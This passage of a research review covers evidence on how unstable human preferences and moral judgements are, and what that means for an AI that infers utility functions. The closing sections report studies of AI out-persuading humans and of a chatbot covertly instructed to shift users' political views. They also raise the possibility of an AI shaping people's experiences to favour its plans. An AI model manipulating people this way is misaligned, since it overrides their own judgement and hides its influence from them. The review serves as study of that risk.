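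It is less clear that the two versions give people the same information. The statement that 200 people "will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader might take it to mean at least 200, and might likewise take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. The reader could then expect the certain programme to save, for example, 250 people in the first version and 150 in the second, while the gamble saves 200 on average in both. Someone with a stable preference for saving as many people as possible would then choose the certain programme in the first version and the gamble in the second, because their beliefs about the certain programme would differ between the versions.

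In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) tested how incomplete descriptions affect framing by varying whether each option mentioned the good part of the outcome, the bad part or both. Depending on the combination, the framing effect grew, shrank or changed direction. Most earlier studies had found no effect when both options were described in full, for example as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". DeKay and Dou still found one, but only 97 participants saw the full descriptions.

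DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults, 477 of whom saw full descriptions, and reproduced all the effects. Missing information therefore explains part of the classic result, but wording still affects choices when the descriptions are complete. An AI inferring preferences from such choices would need to model both what the person thought the options meant and how the wording affected their choice.

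Other kinds of framing have less support. Health campaigns, for example, can stress either the benefits of a check-up or the dangers of missing one. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, find very small differences between the effects of these messages (d of about 0.1).

### Adding a decoy

Adding an option that hardly anyone wants can also change people's choices. Suppose a shop sells a good laptop, A, and a cheaper but slower one, B, and then adds a third that costs as much as A but is slower. The third laptop is a decoy, because A is better in one respect and worse in none. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed in 1982 that adding such a decoy can make people more likely to choose the option it resembles. They used products such as cars, beer and restaurants, each described by a few attributes.

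Suppose a customer who faces this choice repeatedly picks A and B equally often. After the shop adds the decoy, the customer picks A 60% of the time, B 30% and the decoy 10%. In the Boltzmann-rational model, a person is more likely, but not certain, to choose a better option. When the model's reliability parameter β is 1, the gap in utility between A and B is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their shares. The table compares this customer with two others who respond to the decoy differently.

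| Situation | A | B | New laptop | Inferred utility of A minus utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A and B on sale | 50% | 50% | – | ln(50/50) = 0 |
| New laptop takes equally from A and B | 45% | 45% | 10% | ln(45/45) = 0 |
| New laptop takes only from B | 50% | 40% | 10% | ln(50/40) ≈ 0.22 |
| New laptop acts as a decoy for A | 60% | 30% | 10% | ln(60/30) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

No fixed utilities for A and B can produce both the first row and the last. In the model, a new option can reduce the shares of A and B but can't change their ratio, whatever the new option's utility. Changing β doesn't help either, because β multiplies the gap between their utilities, and a gap of zero stays zero.

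The third row doesn't fit the model either, but day-to-day changes in the customer's needs could explain it. On one day in ten, the new laptop might suit them better than B, which they would otherwise have bought. Their ranking on any given day could still be independent of what the shop stocks. This can't explain the last row. If adding a laptop doesn't change the daily rankings, it can reduce A's share but never increase it, so A's share can't rise from 50% to 60%. The decoy effect therefore conflicts with any model in which a person picks the best option according to a ranking that varies randomly but doesn't depend on which options are available.

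An AI that assumed fixed utilities would arrive at a compromise between the two situations. From 100 choices without the decoy and 100 with it, its best estimate of the utility gap would be ln(110/80), or about 0.32. It would then predict that the customer picks A 58% of the time without the decoy and 52% with it, when the true figures are 50% and 60%. The estimate would also depend on how many choices were recorded in each situation, so it would partly reflect how often the shop used decoys.

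Researchers disagree about how often this happens outside the laboratory. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argue that the effect may occur only with products described entirely by numbers, such as a toaster oven with a durability of 7.2 and an ease of cleaning of 5.5. They typically failed to find it when people tasted drinks or chose between hotel rooms with stated prices and photographs showing the quality. Yang and Lynn (2014) reported 91 attempts to produce the effect, of which 11 succeeded.

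*Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* describes how a decoy can even put people off the option it resembles. One explanation is that an unattractive laptop "taints" the similar one beside it. This reversal seems more likely when the options' attributes are not given as numbers, but it also depends on how experimenters arrange the options on the screen. An AI therefore couldn't correct for decoys by subtracting a fixed amount from the value of the option each one resembles.

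Huber, Payne and Puto replied to the critics that the effect depends on buyers noticing that the decoy is worse, and that it is weak in people who already have a strong preference. Itamar Simonson, who worked on the effect with Tversky, told Lee (2014) that it still applies in today's market, with some caveats. Both sides could be right about different settings. A shopper who handles two coats may be largely unaffected by a decoy, but an AI that asked people to compare options by their scores on several scales would recreate the conditions in which decoys work best.

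### Arbitrary numbers and prices

In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published the best-known experiment on anchors and prices. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student treated the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy it. For a cordless keyboard, the 20% of students with the lowest digits offered about $16 on average, and the 20% with the highest offered about $56.

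Yet the students' prices made sense relative to one another. Nearly all of them offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness". An observer who checked only for consistency would miss the arbitrariness, because each student's offers could fit a sensible utility function. It would appear only when an AI had to decide whether to buy a $30 keyboard. The AI would buy one for a student with high digits but not for one with low digits, although the digits have nothing to do with keyboards.

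Later experiments found smaller effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that anchors had very weak effects on what people would pay or accept for common goods and lotteries. In 2014, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of the 2003 experiments, in which people named the payment they wanted for listening to an unpleasant noise. They found a smaller effect than the original, and it was not statistically significant. A meta-analysis that Maniadis published with Lunzheng Li and Constantine Sedikides in 2021 found a moderate effect on prices overall.

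Anchors have much stronger effects on estimates of facts. Klein and colleagues gave participants a number that was clearly too high or too low before asking them to estimate quantities such as the population of Chicago or the height of Mount Everest. The effects ranged from 1.17 to 2.42 in Cohen's d and were significant in every sample. But the participants were guessing at facts they didn't know, so we can't infer from these results how far an anchor can change what someone wants, especially for a product they buy every week.

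### Constructed and discovered preferences

Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no existing preference to report. They form one when asked, using a method suited to the question, so a different question can produce a different preference. Plott disagreed in 1996 and proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. In his view, people have stable preferences but respond impulsively to unfamiliar tasks, and they learn what they want and begin to choose accordingly once they have practice, feedback and a reason to care.

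These accounts predict different effects of practice. If people are discovering stable preferences, presentation should matter less as they gain practice, and people who began with different presentations should end up making the same choices. If they are constructing preferences, practice may make those preferences consistent, but the preferences could still depend on which presentation people saw first.

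Repetition has supported Plott's side more than higher stakes alone, which gave it little support in the experiments with roulette wheels and casino patrons. Grether, who had earlier helped find the most stubborn evidence for the reversals, tested repetition with Cox in *The preference reversal phenomenon*. They had people price bets in second-price auctions, where the next-best offer sets the price. They observed the usual reversals in the first round, but after five rounds the prices mostly agreed with people's choices.

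Auctions also show people other traders' prices, which can act as anchors. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found in 2003 that bids in repeated auctions moved towards the prices from earlier rounds. If that is why people become consistent, their consistency comes partly from the market, and they could settle on different values in another market. This effect is hard to separate from learning, because people who discover that they have been overpricing long shots would also change their bids.

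In *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Kim and Hoffman let people watch the bets being played, without prices, before they made any decisions. Afterwards, people who chose the safe bet asked more for it, on average, than for the long shot. Watching reduced the usual reversal, in which people choose the safe bet but ask more for the long shot, but it remained more common than the opposite reversal. This is roughly what we would expect if unfamiliarity caused some of the inconsistency and the pricing method caused the rest.

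Familiarity with the outcome also seems to reduce the effect of presentation. Decoys had little effect when people could taste the drinks. People rate beef labelled "80% lean" more highly than beef labelled "20% fat", but this difference shrinks or disappears once they have tried the product. These findings support Plott's view for everyday goods, since tasting the beef gives a person better information than the label does. They don't show what happens with outcomes that nobody can sample in advance, such as a career or a treatment for a serious illness.

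Some errors also disappear when people can see the consequences clearly. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together, one between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most popular combination, chosen by 73%, was the certain gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite combination gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is better whatever happens. When the researchers showed another 86 people the two combinations with the totals already worked out, all of them chose the better one. We can easily say what people wanted in this case, because everyone prefers more money to less.

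The best support for Slovic's account comes from studies that change how people think about a choice without changing the choice itself. Query theory says people decide by asking themselves a series of questions, such as what is good about each option. In this theory, earlier questions bring more reasons to mind, and a frame works by changing which question comes first. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) found that changing the order of the questions reduced the frame's effect on choices from a Cohen's d of 0.92 to 0.39. Random error would not explain why the order of a person's thoughts matters so much. But a defender of stable preferences could reply that someone who considers all the reasons in a balanced order is getting closer to what they really want.

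*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates of people's attitudes to risk from 166 papers. It found systematic violations of procedure invariance, the principle that a person's measured preferences should not depend on the method used to measure them. Collecting more data with the same method gives a more precise estimate of what people do under that method, but it does not remove the effects of presentation.

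Another way to compare the two accounts is to ask people whether they regard their inconsistent choices as mistakes. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes conflicting results. Nielsen and Rehbeck found in 2022 that many people endorsed rules of consistent choice and later revised decisions that broke them. Humphrey and Kruse found in 2024 and 2025 that people often kept their original decisions and considered them reasonable in context. Critics of the first study think its design may have made the rules seem more authoritative than they otherwise would. People may therefore have revised their choices out of deference to the experimenters, in which case the revisions don't show that the original choices were mistakes by people's own standards.

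In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic had similarly interviewed 11 of the students who had played for real money and urged them to resolve their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after the experimenter showed that a trader could use their answers to take money from them repeatedly, as with someone whose preferences are circular. The other two refused to change either answer, insisting that both reflected their true feelings.

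Neither account fits all of this evidence. Plott's works best for familiar goods and for decisions where people can see that one option is better in every way. An AI learning about such preferences could reasonably give more weight to choices made after practice. Slovic's seems closer to the truth when people have to weigh considerations against each other, such as the chance of winning against the size of the prize, and have no settled way to do so. One student Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed recognised that his method for choosing bets was inconsistent with his method for pricing them, but thought both were sound enough for betting and said he "wouldn't change them". An AI buying a bet for him would have to decide which method to follow.

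## Surveys and repeated questioning about values and moral judgements

Psychologists who study values usually regard them as steadier than everyday choices. A student who is unsure what a bet is worth may still be certain that honesty matters. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* defines values as broad goals that apply across situations. If people keep such goals for decades, designers might prefer to build a utility function from them instead of from choices that change with the wording of the question. They would need to know how long a person's ranking of values lasts, and whether it determines what that person wants in a particular case.

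### How psychologists measure values

In 1973, the psychologist Milton Rokeach published a survey that asks people to rank the values in two lists of 18 by their importance as guiding principles in life. One list contains goals, such as a comfortable life or a world at peace, and the other contains ways of behaving, such as being forgiving or helpful. *Investigation of Dynamic Value Hierarchy in Environmental Issues* (Heath, 2004) explains that Rokeach printed the values on gummed labels so that people could rearrange them until they were satisfied with the order.

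Shalom Schwartz extended this work in 1992 with a survey of 56 values, which people rate from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). He grouped the values into types, including benevolence, security, self-direction and power, and arranged these in a circle. Neighbouring types, such as power and achievement, tend to go together, while types on opposite sides, such as power and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), tend to conflict. In a later questionnaire, respondents read descriptions of fictional people and rate how similar they themselves are to each one.

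People tend to rate almost every value as important, so researchers often subtract a person's average rating from each of their scores to see which values matter most to that person. Ranking avoids this problem, but it forces people to put values in order even when they have no preference between them. *Value System Stability in the Mass Public* (Ciuk, 2011) describes a 2010 survey experiment that varied the information people had in mind when they answered. Rankings changed less than ratings did, so how stable someone's values appear depends partly on whether they rate or rank them.

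### How long people keep their ranking

Rokeach found a correlation of about 0.75 between the rankings people gave in earlier and later rounds of a survey. A correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the earlier order doesn't help predict the later one.

The Dutch study by Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, covers a much longer period. It followed 1,599 people from 2008 to 2020 and used Rokeach's items to score nine of Schwartz's types. For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the ranking in 2008 and the ranking in 2020:

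| Generation | Average age in 2008 | Median correlation | Range for the middle half of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent generation | 68 | 0.73 | 0.52 to 0.86 |
| Baby boomers | 54 | 0.72 | 0.52 to 0.85 |
| Generation X | 37 | 0.66 | 0.40 to 0.80 |
| Millennials | 21 | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.77 |
| Everyone | 50 | 0.70 | 0.47 to 0.84 |

A correlation of 0.70 is consistent with considerable change. With nine values, a person would get this result if their first and fifth values swapped places and so did two pairs of neighbouring values. A few people reversed their ranking almost completely. The figures probably also overstate how stable individuals are. Most people in the sample put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so even two strangers' rankings would usually agree to some extent. The researchers also included only people who answered all seven surveys, about a quarter of the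 original panel.

Leijen and colleagues also checked whether people who valued something more than others did in one year still did so later. The average correlation was 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full twelve years. Most of the inconsistency was therefore already present between consecutive surveys. If imprecise answers caused all of that early inconsistency, the correlation between people's underlying values over twelve years would be 0.44 / 0.53, or about 0.83. This calculation is rough because values may also fluctuate from month to month, but it suggests that an AI should ask a person about their values several times before concluding that those values have changed.

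A person's most important values seem to change the least. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, surveyed 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart. Respondents saw 21 sets of five values and chose the most and least important in each set. The correlation between the two surveys averaged 0.55 for values and 0.75 for personality traits. But for most values, the correlation was higher when the value was more important to the person. For wealth, it was 0.92 at high importance and 0.25 at low importance. Benevolence and security were exceptions, perhaps because social norms lead people to act on these values even if they don't personally care much about them.

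Young people's values change the most. Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues surveyed 465 high-school students four times between the ages of 15 and 18 (*Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, 2026). Power over others and concern for nature both became more important to the students relative to their other values. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues found that values kept changing until about the age of 40 in two German panels that lasted 18 and 26 years (*Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, 2023). Concern for others and for order and tradition grew with age, while success and power became less important. Armstrong's procedure builds a utility function for one moment in a person's life, so it would make a 21-year-old's values more permanent than they usually are.

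People might give consistent answers about their values just because they have a fixed idea of themselves. Researchers can check this by also asking someone who knows them. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* found that, over three years, other people's reports of a person's values were no less stable than the person's own. This is some evidence that the values themselves are stable, although friends and relatives can also hold on to an old impression.

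### Values in a particular role or dispute

These surveys measure what matters to people in life as a whole. The psychologists Clive Seligman and Albert Katz argued in 1996 that people don't apply a single ranking of values to every issue. When they asked people to rank values with a particular issue in mind, such as abortion, the order differed from the one people gave for their lives in general. For example, someone might generally rank freedom above the sanctity of life but reverse the order when thinking about abortion.

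Heath measured the extent of such changes in two surveys of residents of Victoria, Canada, with 225 and 284 participants. Participants first rated the general importance of many values, including protecting the environment and economic gain. They then read about a local dispute in which these two values conflicted, and rated both again for several versions of the situation. The versions differed in whether the participant stood to benefit, what other people thought, and how soon the environmental damage would occur. The second survey also varied how soon the economic gain would come.

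The ratings changed with the situation, most of all with how soon the damage would occur. Other people's opinions made a difference only when the decision was public. The more strongly people held a value in general, the less the situation affected how they rated it, and people who cared little about either value were the most easily influenced. An AI could therefore use a person's general ranking to predict their priorities in a dispute, but the prediction would be least reliable for people with no strong view.

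Some of these changes are reasonable. A person with a single consistent standard could treat damage next month as more urgent than damage in fifty years. Giving the environment less weight only because the neighbours are listening is harder to defend, unless the person also values getting on with them.

Roles can have a similar effect. In a 2012 study by Ella Daniel and colleagues, about 3,500 adolescents in Israel and Germany rated their values separately for their family, their school and their country. The importance of a value often depended on the setting, especially for older adolescents and immigrants. Daniel and colleagues suggested that immigrants have to deal with the differing expectations of two cultures. The manager who puts candour first at work and loyalty first at home would be an adult example of the same pattern. A general survey would give her one score for honesty and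 one for loyalty, without showing where each applies.

### Asking the same moral question again

A person who ranks their values the same way every year could still judge the same case differently a week later. Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong tested this with six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. They asked 288 people whether someone should do it, then asked them again about a week later. Depending on the dilemma, 8% to 20% of people switched between "should" and "should not". The two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.66.

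Most of the changes in people's answers don't look like progress towards a considered view. When the researchers asked a third time, people who had switched earlier were more likely than others to switch again. People who said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing the dilemmas accounted for less than a fifth of the switches.

*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared answers to moral dilemmas with answers to items from two questionnaires about morality, and found that all three were about equally stable. This suggests that answers to dilemmas don't change only because dilemmas pit strong moral concerns against each other. An AI could not avoid unstable answers just by asking about principles instead of cases.

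The dilemmas are also unlike the questions researchers use to teach AI systems about morality, which often ask people to choose between two options, as *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) notes. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this format by asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions came up in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order. The researchers analysed the answers of 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

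When one patient had a clear advantage, people chose the same patient about 99% of the time. They were less consistent about difficult pairs like this one from the larger study:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly working hours afterwards | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight |

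Overall, 63% of answers favoured patient A. On average, participants gave their own more common answer 86% of the time. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time to each of the six repeated questions.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain these inconsistent answers. People took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. In the larger study, they also had to confirm every decision, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each characteristic, and used the weights to score the patients. On the difficult pairs, people tended to be less consistent when the two patients' scores were closer (the correlation between consistency and the difference in scores was 0.43).

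Their scoring method has the same form as the Boltzmann-rational model for two options, so an AI that uses this model would expect close decisions to vary. But if a person chooses patient A in eight sessions out of ten, an AI that asked only once would have a 20% chance of recording a preference for the other patient. Boerstler and colleagues say that surveys of moral preferences for AI systems almost always ask only once. They also point out that close decisions are the most informative about how a person weighs one consideration against another, so an AI would most need the answers that are least reliable.

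It is less clear whether the weights themselves change. The researchers trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. Models of a simulated person who always followed a fixed rule agreed on only 89%, because 60 answers are not enough to identify the rule exactly. Boerstler and colleagues take the difference between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions. But the simulated person never made random errors, and models of someone with fixed weights who sometimes chose at random would also agree on less than 89% of pairs.

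A person with stable views may also choose patient A one day and patient B the next because they are indifferent between two similar patients. Boerstler and colleagues reply that the patients themselves care about the result. The study had few participants, and they had nothing at stake, so doctors or kidney patients might answer differently.

### The order and language of the questions

Philosophers spend years thinking about such cases, so one might expect their judgements to be steadier. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested professional philosophers on several kinds of moral scenario, including versions of the trolley problem. In the switch case, someone can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people to a track with one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the trolley's path. People are more likely to judge the two cases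 alike if they see the footbridge case first.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the cases affected philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In 2015, the researchers made some participants pause and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case, but this did not reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue. These results are a difficulty for proposals that rely on an idealised self, because the philosophers had much of the knowledge and practice such a self is supposed to have, and their principles still depended on which example came first.

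Most studies of this kind show different versions to different people, so they can't measure how many individuals would contradict themselves. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave the same people both versions for four kinds of framing effect. They concluded that the results strengthen the case against relying on some moral judgements. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found across six studies with 719 participants that people's view of which of two actions is more moral can reverse depending on how researchers ask, much as people choose one bet but put a higher price on another.

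The evidence that language matters is weaker. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014) reported that people were more willing to sacrifice one person for the greater good when they judged moral dilemmas in a foreign language. A popular explanation was that a foreign language dulls emotion. In *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (2015), Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian found that a foreign language weakened people's emotions in both the switch and footbridge cases but changed their judgements only in the footbridge case. They found that the weaker emotions did not account for this change, and suggest that social and moral norms come to mind less easily in a foreign language.

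Later work has reduced the estimated effect. Two preregistered experiments found no reliable difference between German participants' responses to dilemmas in German and in English. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a meta-analysis that found only a very small effect, and only in dilemmas involving direct contact with the victim. *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational, or Just Less Capable* reports that the effect also gets weaker the better people read the foreign language. An AI should therefore question people in a language they know well, but the choice of language probably matters less than the order of the questions.

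### Stable values with unstable verdicts

Rehren found that people's principles and their judgements about cases were similarly stable, and the philosophers' principles changed with the order of the examples. The correlations from value surveys and dilemmas can't be compared directly, because the studies used different scales and the intervals between tests ranged from a week to twelve years. Stability seems to depend more on how clear a person's priorities are than on whether they are stating a principle or judging a case. The Australians' strongest values changed least over time, the Canadians with strong values were the least affected by the situation, and people choosing between kidney patients were most consistent when one patient was clearly ahead.

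Even someone whose ranking of values never changes can give different verdicts on a close case. Suppose a woman compares patients only by how many years of life each would gain and how long each has waited. She gives 1 point for each year of life gained, and for each year of waiting she gives 2.3 points on Monday and 2.7 on Thursday. The patients differ by at most 25 years of life gained and 6 years of waiting.

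| | Monday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Most that years of life gained can add | 25 | 25 |
| Most that waiting can add | 6 × 2.3 = 13.8 | 6 × 2.7 = 16.2 |
| A gains 20 more years, B has waited 2 years longer | 20 − 4.6 = 15.4, so A | 20 − 5.4 = 14.6, so A |
| A gains 5 more years, B has waited 2 years longer | 5 − 4.6 = 0.4, so A | 5 − 5.4 = −0.4, so B |

On both days, she would tell a survey that years of life matter more than waiting, and she would make the same choice for the first pair of patients. But a small change in the weight she gives to waiting reverses her choice for the second pair. To predict that choice, an AI needs to know whether a year of waiting is worth more or less to her than 2.5 years of life, and it can't learn this from how she ranks the two considerations.

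Ratings don't solve this problem. If she rates one value 7 and another 6, the ratings don't show how much of the first she would give up for a given amount of the second. The amounts matter because someone who puts family security above an exciting life may still accept a slightly riskier job that is much more interesting. A researcher could ask about such exchanges directly, but those questions would be about particular cases, and people's answers vary when the cases are close.

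People can also give the same answer over time while changing what they mean by it. A man who rates equality at 6 for twenty years may at first be thinking of equal treatment under the law and later of equal incomes. He would then want an AI to pursue different policies than before.

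## Evidence that bodily states, experience and persuasion change what people want

The woman comparing kidney patients gave slightly more weight to waiting time on Thursday than on Monday, for no particular reason. Other changes in what people want have causes that researchers can produce on purpose, for example by questioning people before and after lunch or having them talk to a persuasive chatbot. These causes matter more for the proposal than random variation, because a superintelligent AI could produce them too.

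### Choosing for a different state

A person may want chocolate when hungry and an apple when full. A utility function can represent this by treating "chocolate when hungry" and "chocolate when full" as separate outcomes. The difficulty comes when people choose for a later time, when they will be in a different state.

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, studied this with 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam. They promised each person a free snack at a set time a week later, and asked them to choose between fruit and less healthy snacks, such as chocolate bars and crisps. Some people chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most would be hungry. Delivery was also set for one of these two times, making four groups of 50. When the researchers returned with the snacks, they let everyone choose again.

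When people chose a snack a week in advance, they took their future hunger into account. But their current hunger also affected the choice, although it had no bearing on what they would want then. Hungry people chose unhealthy snacks more often. When it was time to receive the snack, people chose unhealthy ones far more often than they had in advance.

The economist George Loewenstein attributes the effect of current hunger to an "empathy gap" between a person's present and future selves. People find it hard to imagine being in another bodily state, much as they find it hard to imagine someone else's feelings. After a huge dinner, they may plan to skip breakfast and then eat the usual one. In *Assessing Projection Bias in Consumers' Food Preferences*, a later study of food choice, the term for this is projection bias: people foresee the direction in which their preferences will change but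 underestimate the size of the change. Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin modelled it in 2003. In its simplest form:

predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the later state + α × value in the present state

If α is 0, the prediction is correct, and if α is 1, the person expects no change. Suppose chocolate is worth 8 to someone when they are hungry and 2 when they are full, while an apple is worth 4 in either state. If α is 0.4 and they choose an after-lunch snack while hungry, they predict that the chocolate will be worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. So they order the chocolate, and once they are full they wish they had ordered the apple.

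Read and van Leeuwen argue that people switched to unhealthy snacks on delivery because they give extra weight to whatever is immediate, like the agent who set off for a vegetarian café and went into a doughnut shop. Projection bias doesn't explain this switch, which could happen even if people were equally hungry on both occasions.

Hunger can also affect choices unrelated to food. Skrynka and Vincent (2019), in *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, found that hunger made people much less willing to wait for food, and that about a quarter of this effect carried over to other rewards. An AI that asked a hungry person how to invest their savings might therefore judge them more impatient than they usually are.

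Read and van Leeuwen think the preferences that should count are those people will have when the consequences arrive. This rule is sensible for snacks, and an AI could follow it by estimating α and correcting for it. The rule is worse for addiction. Ariely and Loewenstein describe a study of heroin addicts who had just received a maintenance dose of a substitute drug. They valued an extra dose to be received a week later about half as highly as addicts who were asked shortly before their maintenance dose. A person in treatment may want an AI to follow their judgement from when they aren't craving the drug, even if they will be craving it when the consequences arrive.

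### Sexual arousal

Ariely and Loewenstein (2006), in *The Heat of the Moment*, tested how sexual arousal affects answers to questions about sex. The participants were 35 male students at the University of California, Berkeley, who answered on laptops. Eleven answered only in their ordinary state, and the other 24 answered both in that state and while aroused, on different days. On a scale from 0 (no) to 100 (yes), the 24 students' average answer to whether "just kissing" is frustrating was 41 in the ordinary state and 69 during arousal. Their average answer to whether they could enjoy sex with someone they hated rose from 53 to 77. Arousal also affected their answers about unsafe sex and morally questionable ways of obtaining sex.

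Ariely and Loewenstein argue that the students could not predict how arousal would influence them. If they could, they could have allowed for it when they answered calmly about situations in which they expected to be aroused. The experience of being aroused didn't seem to help either. Twelve students answered while calm both before and after their aroused session, and their two sets of answers were statistically indistinguishable.

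The study was small, included only men and relied on what they said they would do. *Love on the Brain*, a later thesis, found that arousal affected sexual decisions less than the 2006 study had. Crosby (2021) describes an experiment in which arousal made both men and women take more risks at blackjack, and studies in which aroused people were less inclined to use condoms. The effect therefore isn't confined to one group of students, though its size is uncertain.

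### Experiences that change the person who judges them

Hunger and arousal soon pass, and most adults have been in both states often enough to know something about each. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul considers experiences that are new to a person and may change them for good, such as having a first child. She compares them to an offer to become a vampire. The argument has roughly these steps:

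1. To choose rationally by the usual theory, people need to know how much they value each outcome.
2. They can't know what some new lives would be like for them until they live them, so they can't assign those lives a value beforehand.
3. Living such a life may also change what they care about.
4. Even if they could predict this change, they would still have to decide whether to judge the new life by their present values or by the values it would give them.

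Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, replies in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that decision theory can handle both difficulties. People who don't know how much they would value the new life can assign probabilities to the possibilities, using what others report about that life. They can deal with the change in values by taking a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves.

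For example, suppose a woman values a life without children at 6 and a life with them at 4. If she had a child, she would value life with children at 9, and if she didn't, her values would stay the same. She gives her present self a weight of w and her future self a weight of 1 − w. Remaining childless then scores 6, and having a child scores 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w, so she should have a child if w is less than 0.6. If she also counted a past self who had vowed never to have children, the result could be different.

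The calculation assumes that a parent's 9 and a non-parent's 6 are on the same scale, and it doesn't determine w. The choice also affects whose values enter the average, because the future self who values parenthood at 9 exists only if the woman has a child. An AI that could arrange her experiences could therefore add to the average whichever future selves favoured its plans.

### What AI persuasion does to opinions

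An AI can also influence people by talking to them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first experiment, people in the UK rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared their results with those of people who chatted about a non-political topic.

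Ordinary people moved their partners' ratings by 4.7 points, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved them by 8.3. The AI systems moved ratings by 4.6 points more than these debaters did. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards, these debaters moved ratings by 9.7 points, still 4.1 less than the AI in the same experiment.

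The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion well, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

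People also acted on what the AI told them. In the final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

But most of the effect on opinions faded. Among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect reliably. The researchers found no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations.

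These people had agreed to a conversation about a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could also persuade people during ordinary use. They built a general-purpose assistant, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used a normal version throughout, some of whom had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

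Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points on the same question.

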